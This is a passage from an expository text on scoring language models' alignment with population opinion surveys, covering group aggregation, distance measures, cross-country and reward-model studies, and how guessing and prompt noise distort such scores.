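Here P(y) is the share of the population that chooses answer y, P(y | g) is the share within group g, and w_g is the fraction of the population that belongs to g. Suppose Country A has 10 million adults, 30% of whom would take in a parent, and Country B has 90 million, 70% of whom would. The share for both countries together is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.66. A model that outputs yes 66% of the time matches the combined population exactly, but its rate differs from Country B's by 0.04 and from Country A's by 0.36. By this measure, a model aligned with humanity as a whole is aligned mostly with the countries where most people live.

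A model can fit a population perfectly in aggregate while making large errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second favour some option. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall figure of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

- Whole population: people ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, model ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5, error 0
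- First group: ½ × (|0.2 - 0.8| + |0.8 - 0.2|) = 0.6
- Second group: ½ × (|0.8 - 0.2| + |0.2 - 0.8|) = 0.6

Wu and Bodhwani offer this example only as a mathematical possibility, but it means that an aggregate score is no evidence that a model fits the groups well. A model that fits every group well does fit the whole population well, provided we weight the groups the same way for people and model. The aggregate error then can't exceed the weighted average of the group errors, because errors can cancel but can't grow when we add them up.

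Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against building a single system to maximise the combined preferences of all humanity. They think it would have to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that the preferences alone cannot morally justify such a comparison. They also think that computing the best action would be intractable and that no developer would have an incentive to build the system. They prefer many systems, each with norms for its own use, so that self-driving cars follow the rules of the road and assistants avoid harmful language.

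Gabriel gives reasons for going beyond single societies. Some societies support oppressive practices, decent people in different societies still come into conflict over what is right, and advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. However, at the global level he wants a set of principles that people with different views could share. This is compatible with rejecting humanity's average opinion as a guide to family duty.

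A reference population is also defined at a particular time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current fine-tuning methods, including pluralistic ones, for treating preferences as homogeneous and unchanging. If opinion in Country B shifts, a model can become less aligned with the country even if the model stays the same.

### A lower bound on default error

The model's distances from Countries A and B had to add up to at least the distance between the two countries. The same is true of any two groups if the prompt doesn't reveal which one the user belongs to. The model then has one distribution of answers for everybody, which we can call M. Let P and Q be the opinion distributions of the two groups. For every answer y,

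|P(y) - Q(y)| ≤ |P(y) - M(y)| + |M(y) - Q(y)|

because a detour through a third number can't be shorter than the direct route. Adding this up over all the answers and halving gives the triangle inequality for total variation distance:

D(P, Q) ≤ D(P, M) + D(M, Q)

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the groups are 0.6 apart, so the model's errors for the two groups must add up to at least 0.6, and at least one error must be 0.3 or more. This limit doesn't depend on the model's capability and would apply even to a model that knew everything about both groups.

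The developer can still choose how to distribute the error. Suppose the first group makes up 60% of users and the second 40%.

| Default answers favouring the option | Error for first group | Error for second group | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (matches the first group) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 56% (matches the whole population) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.288 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% (matches the second group) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

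Matching the larger group exactly and ignoring the smaller one gives the lowest average error. Matching the whole population gives a slightly higher average, and splitting the error equally gives a higher one still, but only the equal split keeps both groups' errors down to 0.3. Which option is best depends on what is fair to the two groups.

The limit for a whole survey depends on the distance between the groups, averaged over its questions. On questions where the groups agree, the limit is zero and any default error is avoidable. A default error of 0.3 can therefore be the best possible compromise on one question but entirely avoidable on another, so researchers should report the distance between the groups alongside the model's scores.

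Once the model knows which group it is serving, it can use a different M for each, and the limit disappears. With M equal to P for the first group and to Q for the second, both errors are zero. Partial knowledge helps in proportion. Suppose the model guesses a user's group correctly with probability c and then answers with that group's distribution. Its error for each group is

(1 - c) × D(P, Q)

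The error in the example is 0.3 when c = 0.5 (a coin toss) and 0.06 when c = 0.9. A more capable model may raise c by making better use of clues in the prompt, but without any clue c stays at 0.5.

With c = 0, the formula gives 0.6, the error of the model that confused the two groups. If that model had ignored the group labels and split its answers evenly, its error would have been 0.3. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring the gain from steering as the default error minus the steered error, both against the same human data. Here the gain is -0.3 for each group, while the aggregate error is zero with or without the labels.

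This limit applies to opinions. It applies to preferences about replies only to the extent that the groups want incompatible ones. A single free-text reply can set out both the case for taking the job and the case for staying, and people in both countries might be content with it.

### Objections to demographic groups

The calculations treat a population as a set of separate groups, each with its own opinion distribution, but real people belong to many groups at once. The woman with the job offer may be under 40, religious and from a city, and knowing each group's opinions isn't enough to determine the opinions of people who belong to all three. Suppose half of a country is old and half is urban, with equal numbers in each of the four combinations. If 60% of old people and 40% of urban people agree with a statement, the share among old urban people could be anything from 20% to 80%. The mixture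 formula also doesn't work for overlapping groups, because it would count some people twice.

Researchers can avoid the overlap by defining groups as combinations of traits, but the samples quickly become too small. Two sexes, five age bands, five levels of education and six religions make 300 combinations, so a survey of 1,500 people has an average of five respondents in each. If a group is evenly split on a question, the standard error of the estimated share on either side is 1.3 percentage points with 1,500 respondents and 22 points with five. A model could then appear badly aligned with a group because the survey estimated that group's opinions imprecisely.

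Statisticians often handle groups with little data by pulling their estimates towards those of larger groups. Wu and Bodhwani accept this if researchers state the assumptions behind it. The method assumes that small groups resemble larger ones, which could hide the differences that researchers study small groups to find. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that shows disagreement where there is little is probably relying on stereotypes.

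Even accurate data on a group's opinions is a poor guide to what any one member thinks. In a group where 80% favour an option, a model that always gives the majority answer will contradict 20% of members. A model that matches the group's distribution exactly, by drawing its answer at random for each user, will contradict 32% of them on average (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Matching the group more closely can therefore serve its members worse, at least if they want answers they agree with. Learning what a particular user thinks would solve this, but the model would then be aligned with a person rather than a population.

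Steering a model by group label may also produce caricatures. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this on 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability, with 3,200 human participants in the United States. They told four models to answer as someone with a given identity and collected 100 free-text answers per question. They compared these with answers from people who had the identity and from people without it who answered as if they had it.

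For some groups, the models sounded more like the imitators. When asked what it is like to have the identity in American society, they did so in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures on each of four models) for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. GPT-4, speaking about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

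The answers also varied less than those of real people, for nearly every model, group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only about three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, turned the text into nonsense before the answers became as varied as people's. For Black men and women, using names typical of the group usually worked better than using labels, perhaps because training text often includes its author's name but rarely the author's race.

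Wang and colleagues ran these models in the summer of 2023, so the numbers are out of date. They expect the problems to last as long as developers train models to predict web text, for two reasons. The first is that text mentioning an identity is often written by outsiders, which is plausible and would affect a highly capable model too. The second, that training rewards the most likely continuation and so erases variety, is less convincing. The usual training objective is best satisfied by giving every continuation its true probability, so a model that learned perfectly would keep the variety. Jang and colleagues' work on OLMo-2 suggests that post-training causes much of the loss of variety, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about training on human feedback.

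Their results also limit what a good steered fit can show. A model may state the right percentage of people with impaired vision who favour some immigration policy and still give reasons that none of them would give, which multiple-choice surveys can't detect.

### Groups as units for auditing

Wu and Bodhwani defend demographic categories for a limited purpose, as "tools for defining and auditing a reference population", and reject the assumption that a group has one canonical viewpoint. An auditor might compare a model's default answers with the opinions of several age groups and find that the answers differ most from those of people over 60. This comparison doesn't require the model to have information about a user's age or how old people talk.

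Using groups to audit a model avoids several of the objections. The groups can overlap, because the auditor reports each group's error separately and doesn't add them up. Small samples give wide margins of error, but the auditor can publish those margins, whereas a model steered with the same data would give confident answers based on noise. An audit of default behaviour puts no group labels in the prompt, so it can't trigger the caricatures that Wang and colleagues found.

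Errors can cancel within an age group just as they can within a country. For example, a model might give different answers in two languages and misrepresent the speakers of each in opposite directions. Auditors can look for this by splitting the group further, until the samples become too small. They also have to decide which groups to check, and they can't check a group that the survey left out.

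Finding a gap in an audit doesn't settle whether the developer should close it. Part of the gap for people over 60 may be unavoidable if they disagree with everyone else and the model doesn't know who is asking. Another part may come from questions on which most of them are wrong about the facts, and the developer shouldn't close that part. If the rest is large, the developer still has to choose a remedy. The obvious one is to tell the model the user's age, but that brings back the risk of stereotyping. The developer could avoid using age by asking users what they want or by changing the default answers.

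## Scoring a model against a population's survey answers

To get one score for how closely a model's answers to a survey match those of a group, such as people over 60, researchers usually choose the questions, extract the model's opinion distribution on each one, measure its distance from the group's distribution, and average the results. Researchers make different choices at every step, and some of these affect which models and groups appear to match well.

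### From a questionnaire to a score

Many survey questions don't suit a model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, started with about 259 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey and kept 144. They dropped questions about the respondent's last twelve months or conditions in "this country", and questions with a right answer, such as which countries have permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

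Researchers estimate the model's distribution of answers from its next-word probabilities, from its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or from the percentages it gives when asked for them. Meister and colleagues found that these methods can give very different results, so two studies may disagree only because they used different methods. Researchers calculate the group's distribution by counting its members' answers, usually with weights that correct for who took part in the survey.

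Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the score in a general form:

A(M, G) = average over all questions of [1 - D(M, G) / D_max]

M and G are the opinion distributions of the model and the group on a question, D is a distance between them, and D_max is its largest possible value. The score therefore runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical on every question). If D is total variation distance, D_max is 1.

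Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If most of a group answers "agree strongly", a model that answers "agree" is closer to them than one that answers "disagree strongly", but both count as equally wrong. For ordered options, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of moving needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by three options costs 0.3. With N options in order, the distance is

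W = Σ |F_M(k) - F_G(k)|, for k from 1 to N - 1

where F(k) is the share of answers that fall on the first k options. W is largest, at N - 1, when one distribution is entirely at one end of the scale and the other is entirely at the opposite end. The score for a question is therefore 1 - W / (N - 1).

If the options have no order, as in a question about which political party someone supports, a common choice is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

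J = √(½ KL(M, H) + ½ KL(G, H))

Here H is the average of M and G, and KL(P, H) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / H(y)) measures how badly H predicts answers drawn from P. J is at most 1, so the score is 1 - J.

Suppose a survey asks people in Country B whether they agree that adult children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone, and two models answer the same question:

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
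|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model X | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Model Y | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The cumulative shares for Country B are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For Model X they are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, so W = 0.3 and the score is 1 - 0.3/3 = 0.90. For Model Y they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, so W = 0.9 and the score is 0.70. The other distances give different results:

| Distance | Model X | Model Y |
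|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Total variation | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model X scores 0.90 or 0.67 on the same answers, depending on the distance used, so a score means little unless we know which distance produced it. The 0.90 also sounds better than it is, because 30% of the answers are in the wrong place. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists earlier studies that used these two distances, plain accuracy, KL divergence or mean squared difference. The pattern across countries depends less on the choice of measure. When Liu and colleagues rescored their models with two other measures, the results correlated with the Wasserstein scores at 0.86 to 0.93.

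Averaging over questions also discards information about which answers go together. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that chooses yes or no at random for each question, with equal probability, gets a perfect score, even though half the time it answers yes to one question and no to the other, which nobody in the population did.

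### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The procedure became common after OpinionQA, which Santurkar and others built in 2023 from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion surveys. OpinionQA covers 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party, so researchers can see which groups a model's answers resemble. Santurkar and others took the model's next-word probabilities for each answer choice and used the Wasserstein distance to compare them with the distribution of people's answers.

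In the same year, Durmus and others extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance and tested one model, Anthropic's Claude. Liu and colleagues report that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

### Countries, languages and periods

Liu and colleagues returned to these questions with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and the latest wave of the World Values Survey. They had the models state percentages and scored them with the Wasserstein distance. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. Every model fitted some countries better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Although its developer is Chinese, its fit with China was not especially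 high, and its pattern across countries was similar to GPT-4's.

These scores measure prediction more than default alignment. Even without steering, the models were prompted to give a distribution based on their "understanding of how humans may respond". A low score for Egypt may therefore mean that the model's understanding of human opinion leaves out much of what Egyptians think, and it doesn't show which views the model's own advice would favor.

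Some countries are also easier to fit than others. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues averaged the opinion distributions of all the countries and scored this "average human" against each one. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the average human for the United States, better for some developed countries, and worse for most others. DeepSeek-R1's score for Chile was among its highest, but the average human scored even higher there. Chileans' answers are apparently close to the world average, so a model can score well on them without capturing much that is specific to Chile. Three of the eight models didn't beat the average human for any country.

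For the language comparison, Liu and colleagues chose ten countries where the survey used only one language, and translated the whole prompt into that language. They did this both with and without an instruction to answer as a member of the country. Here are the average scores of the eight models for four of the countries:

| Country | English | Own language | English, with country named | Own language, with country named |
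|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

For China and Germany, changing the prompt's language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. Across all models, countries and prompt types, using the country's own language improved the fit in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The fit for Uruguay barely improved, perhaps because so many other countries use Spanish. The contrast with GlobalOpinionQA may come from the newer models or the use of stated percentages. But Liu and colleagues scored each language only against its own country, so a Chinese prompt might also have moved the answers closer to Germany's.

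Other studies from 2026 suggest that prompting a model in a population's language or naming its country may not bring the model's answers closer to that population's. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The answers changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models often shifted their answers substantially when the prompt mentioned a country, but not always towards the views of people who live there. *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, which tested over thirty models on professionally worded survey questions in eight European languages, found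 that the consistency of the answers varied greatly from question to question. An average over a survey can hide this variation, since a prompt may improve the fit on some questions and worsen it on others.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models with three successive waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions that all three share. The models' answers were closest to the latest wave. The suggested explanation is that recent web text is more plentiful and that post-training uses present-day annotators. This is plausible, but the way Liu and colleagues selected countries favours the latest wave. For each model, they kept only the countries that it fitted about as well as the average human did in that wave. Most countries failed because the model fitted them too poorly. If a country passed partly by luck, the model would tend to fit it less well in the earlier waves, even without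 any bias towards the present.

### Ten commercial models in Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a Ghent University study by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), compared ten commercial models' answers with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers chose this survey partly because current models have probably memorised questions and published results from the World Values Survey. They asked each model 47 opinion questions in English, 20 times each, without naming a population, so the scores measure default alignment. The main results omit questions that at least one model refused every time. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores may miss some of the larger disagreements between models and people.

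Wightman and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer and compared it with every respondent individually:

score = 1 - |respondent's answer - model's answer| / number of options

They then averaged the scores over questions and people. This differs from comparing distributions, because the model gets only one answer per question. The group's median answer scores highest, but even that can score badly if the group disagrees. Suppose half of a group picks 1 on a five-point scale and half picks 5. Any answer from 1 to 5 is then 2 points away from people on average and scores 1 - 2/5 = 0.6. If everyone had picked 3, a model that answered 3 would have scored 1. Differences between groups' scores can therefore reflect how much their members disagree, as well as which group the model leans toward.

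The overall scores ranged from 0.581, for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5, to 0.745, for Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows this range alongside the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest model | 0.164 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria (the highest and lowest countries) | 0.090 |
| Best-fitting and worst-fitting religious denominations | 0.051 |
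| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The largest country gap is a little over half the range between models, and the income gap is less than a quarter of it. On this measure, the model someone uses matters more than their country or income. Fit was still systematically better for people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and worse for religious people, especially Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Some of this pattern may come from questions about gender equality and gay rights, where most models either answer in favor of equal rights or refuse to answer.

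The differences between models are harder to interpret. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers to allow for their inconsistency, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4's overall score ran from 0.594 to 0.650, while the differences between groups stayed stable. They conclude that a single score means little. A habit of choosing the middle of the scale may also raise a model's score, since a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Mistral Large has this habit, as does one Claude Opus model, which is version 4.7 in the main text and 4.6 in the appendix. Mistral Large and these two Opus versions have the three highest scores. To check whether such habits could explain the group differences, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. Its scores varied between groups, but not in a way that explained the main pattern.

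They also tested whether the country gaps arise only because some countries have more educated or less religious populations. They gave extra weight to respondents whose traits are common across Europe but unusual in their own country, until every country had roughly the same mix of traits. This hardly changed the gaps. The standard deviation of the country averages, between 0.017 and 0.032 depending on the model, fell by at most 0.0025. So a Bulgarian and a Swede of similar education, income and religion still tend to differ in how well the models fit them.

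Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and adding 15 social traits raised this to between 28% and 43%. The rest, more than half of the variation, was between people with similar traits in the same country, or at least followed no pattern the analysis could find. Country mattered much less for most models on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of tradition or success. Auditors who used only these questions could easily conclude that nationality matters little.

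### Reward models

Assistants learn some of their leanings from reward models, so Elle applied the same kind of score to seven open reward models. Reward models don't write replies, so refusals and bad formatting are not a problem. Elle turned each model's rewards into an opinion distribution by giving each option a share proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward.

On data from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, the reward models' fit with all participants ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B (these are Jensen-Shannon scores, so they aren't comparable with the Ghent figures). The choice of model affected the score more than the choice of demographic group did. On OpinionQA, Elle ranked the groups by how well each model fitted them. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means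 no relation. So the reward models differed in overall fit, but they tended to fit the same groups better than others.

This agreement varied widely between traits. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The citizenship figure is less informative than it looks because, with only two groups, any two models either agree completely (1) or disagree completely (-1). If five of the seven models fitted one group better and two fitted the other better, the average over all 21 pairs would be 0.05. On PRISM, the correlations within traits were lower, from 0.08 to 0.66.

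Some of the variation in level may come from converting scores into shares. If a model scores two options 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. A model that scores them 2 and 0 prefers the same option, but the shares are 88% and 12%. Against a group that splits 60 to 40, the first model has a total variation distance of 0.13 and the second 0.28. A reward model with widely spaced scores can therefore fit a divided population badly even if it always prefers the majority's answer.

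Elle suggests that more capable models might fit better, but does not test this. Its seven models provide little evidence either way. Pythia-7B scored higher than the smaller Pythia-1B (0.930 against 0.833), but Beaver, which is about as large as Pythia-7B, scored lowest. The global-opinion study has somewhat better evidence. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the unsteered fit with China rose from 0.719 for the smallest to 0.827 for the largest. However, those scores again reflect prediction more than default alignment.

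Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a group in the prompt. This mostly failed, and the models usually fitted a group better without the description. Language models in the global-opinion study did respond to such prompts, but a developer who trains an assistant with a reward model can't assume that naming a group to the reward model will produce rewards that suit that group.

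### Level of fit and order of groups

We can split a model's score for a group into the model's average score over all groups, which is its level, and the group's deviation from that average. Here are invented scores for two models and three groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model Y | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Both models have the same order of groups and the same gap of 0.10 between the first and the last. But Model X fits Group 3 better than Model Y fits Group 1. An audit that reported only the gap would show no difference between the models, and one that reported only the level of fit would not show that Group 3 comes last in both. Similarly, in the Ghent results, Claude Opus 4.7 would fit Bulgarians better than GPT-5.5 fits Swedes if the average gap between Sweden and Bulgaria applied to every model.

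There is fairly good evidence that models share an order of groups, from best fitted to worst. Apart from the reward models, Wightman and colleagues found similar group deviations across their ten models, and all eight models in the global-opinion study fitted the United States and Canada relatively well and Egypt and Myanmar relatively badly. In the Ghent study, however, some models fitted young people better and others fitted old people better. The order can also change completely between studies. Elle's reward models fitted less educated Americans from the South best, while the commercial models fitted highly educated Europeans best. These studies differ in their models, questions and populations, so it isn't clear which difference changed the order.

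Two models can match the same groups most and least closely without sharing a leaning. Suppose one group splits 50 to 50 on a yes/no question, and 90% of another group says yes. A model that answers yes 60% of the time is 0.10 from the first group and 0.30 from the second. A model that answers yes 45% of the time is 0.05 from the first and 0.45 from the second. Both models are closer to the evenly split group, although one leans toward yes and the other toward no. Comparisons with the average human or a hypothetical midpoint model are useful because they show how much of the order would appear without any particular leaning.

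A change of method can also affect level and order differently. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and changed the examples in their prompts, and the new country scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher. But a correlation stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount, so this test supports the pattern across countries and doesn't show that the level is stable, which it wasn't in the Ghent study.

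Developers can raise a model's average score without narrowing the gap between groups, or the reverse. If Model X's scores for Groups 1 and 2 fell to Group 3's score of 0.75, the gap would disappear, but the model would not fit any group better. If all three scores rose by 0.05, the model would fit every group better, but the gap would remain. For the same reason, a finding that more capable models have higher average scores would not show whether Group 3 was catching up.

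## What a survey score picks up besides alignment

A model that can't interpret a survey question can still get a perfect score for its fit with a population. Suppose the question has two options and the model picks one at random. If the score is 1 minus the total variation distance, the model scores 1.0 against a group that splits 50 to 50 and 0.6 against a group that splits 90 to 10. The model's answers don't depend on which group it is compared with, so the gap of 0.4 comes entirely from how much each group's members disagree.

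### Guessing

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether this effect could explain published results. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and compared the models' next-word probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

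All the models favoured or avoided the option labelled "A", regardless of its content. The researchers therefore repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. After this, the base models' answers were spread about equally across the options on every question. Americans split almost evenly on whether they are male or female, and most say no when asked if they have given birth in the past year, but the base models split about evenly on both questions. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

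Averaging over option orders can itself produce a uniform distribution. A model that always picks the first of two options gets 50% on each when both orders are averaged. So a uniform distribution may mean that the model chose by position, not that it was undecided.

Census questions are also an odd test, because a model has no sex or health insurance to report. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the better the models fitted that group. Santurkar and others had reported that base models fitted people with low incomes and political moderates best, and widowed people and those over 65 badly. In the surveys they used, people with low incomes and moderates had the most evenly spread answers of the groups in their demographic categories, while widowed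 people and those over 65 had the least evenly spread.

This confound can also create a false link between fit and capability. Before the correction for order, larger base models gave more evenly spread answers, because the smallest models had the strongest preference for "A". This trend disappeared after the correction. Without the correction, a researcher who plotted fit against size could have concluded that larger models represent divided groups better.

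Newer models seem to guess less. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* tested its most consistent models on 5,760 versions of each five-option question, and Llama-3.1-70B gave its most common answer 59% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When researchers sample answers instead of reading off probabilities, post-trained models often repeat one answer almost every time, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. This repetition biases the score in the opposite direction from guessing. A model that always answers yes scores 0.5 against an evenly split group and 0.9 against a group in which 90% say yes, so it seems best aligned with groups whose members mostly give the same answer it does.

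*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that the models it tested gave similar answers for all countries, close to the midpoint on nearly every dimension. Its alignment measure therefore accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

A simpler correction is to subtract the score that random answers would get. Here is a model that puts 70% on one option, compared with a group that splits evenly and a group in which 90% choose that option:

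| | Group split 50 to 50 | Group split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score of random answers | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Difference | -0.20 | +0.20 |

The model appears to fit both groups equally well on raw scores, but it beats guessing only for the second. However, the correction favours one-sided groups, because no model can score higher than random answers on a group that splits 50 to 50. The largest possible gain over random answers is 0 for the first group and 0.40 for the second.

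Comparisons between groups are cleaner when guessing gives the same score for each. 30% of people in Country A and 70% in Country B say yes, so random answers score 0.80 against both. The model that answered yes 20% of the time scored 0.90 for Country A and 0.50 for Country B. Guessing can't explain that gap, because random answers would have produced none.

### Noise from seeds and wording

A model that understands a question may still answer it differently when someone rephrases the instructions or just runs it again. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this noise with the differences between models. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular ones. For each model and question, they calculated

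noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds. σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers to the question. If a model's answers vary by 0.4 between seeds and 0.8 between wordings, and the models' averages vary by 1.0, the ratio is 1.2. One survey run then can't reliably distinguish that model from the average model.

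The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question, or 42%, and above 2 for 14 of them. The median was 0.87. Three more pairs have no ratio because the model refused to answer. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. The median ratio for one question fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when Nguyen and Ahmad replaced "the role of God" with the survey's own wording, "How important is God".

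These figures don't tell us much about the strongest current models. Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the other three are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the prompts were in English. The formula adds the two kinds of noise, and Nguyen and Ahmad describe the sum as a conservative upper bound. If the two kinds are independent, 0.4 and 0.8 combine to √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, and the ratio in the example falls below 1. They could not vary the seed for Claude and counted its seed noise as zero, which may understate its total noise.

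A more basic limitation is that σ_culture, despite its name, measures how much models differ from each other, not how much cultures do. If all twelve models answered a question almost identically, the ratio could be high even for a steady model. The ratio would not show whether the noise was large compared with the gap between, say, Sweden and Bulgaria.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared noise from question format with differences between countries. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

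The number of options can matter even more. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They think the apparent ranking came more from the format than from any stable preference. But GPT-4o may instead have learned to call all lives equal while still favoring some countries when it had no neutral option. Either way, an auditor who used only one of the two scales would have been misled about how the model behaves.

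### Why consistency links capability to the score

Larger post-trained models are usually less sensitive to changes in how a question is presented. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* varied the language of each question, the order of the options, whether letters or numbers labelled them, and the last character of the prompt. The share of answers that matched a model's most common answer was 44% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 45% for 14 billion, 51% for 32 billion and 59% for 72 billion. Of more than thirty models, only seven exceeded 40%, and all seven were post-trained.

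This affects alignment scores even if the models have the same leaning. Suppose two models would each answer yes 90% of the time whenever they responded to the content of a question. The stronger model does so for 90% of prompts and the weaker one for only 20%, and both pick at random otherwise. The stronger model then answers yes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time, and the weaker one 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. These are their scores:

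| | Group with 90% yes | Group with 50% yes |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Weaker model | 0.68 | 0.92 |

A researcher would find that alignment rises with capability when comparing the models with the first group, and falls when comparing them with the second. The models differ only in how often they respond to the content of the question.

But consistency doesn't always increase with capability. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, the noise-to-signal ratio was above 1 on six of ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for GPT-4o-mini. They suggest, without direct evidence, that the larger model may hedge or rephrase its answers in ways that their software misread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fairly low median ratio of 0.46, yet when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it changed its original answer in 25 of 29 other versions of the prompt. Most of these changes must have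 been small, since the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

Consistency also depends on the topic. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree and measured their entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1.585 if it gives all three equally often. On a question about employing men over women, Llama-3.1-70B had an entropy of 0.26 and Qwen2.5-72B had 0.06. On a question about a duty to care for parents, Llama-3.1-70B had 0.62 and Qwen2.5-72B had 1.41. Qwen2.5-72B's score on that question would therefore depend heavily on which versions of the prompt a researcher used.

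### How answers hang together

A score averaged over separate questions doesn't show whether a model's opinions correlate with each other as people's do. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with Phi-3-mini, a small model, and 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They steered the model to represent ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives, either by describing the group in the prompt or by using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group. On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer than prompting to the real answers for eight of the ten groups.

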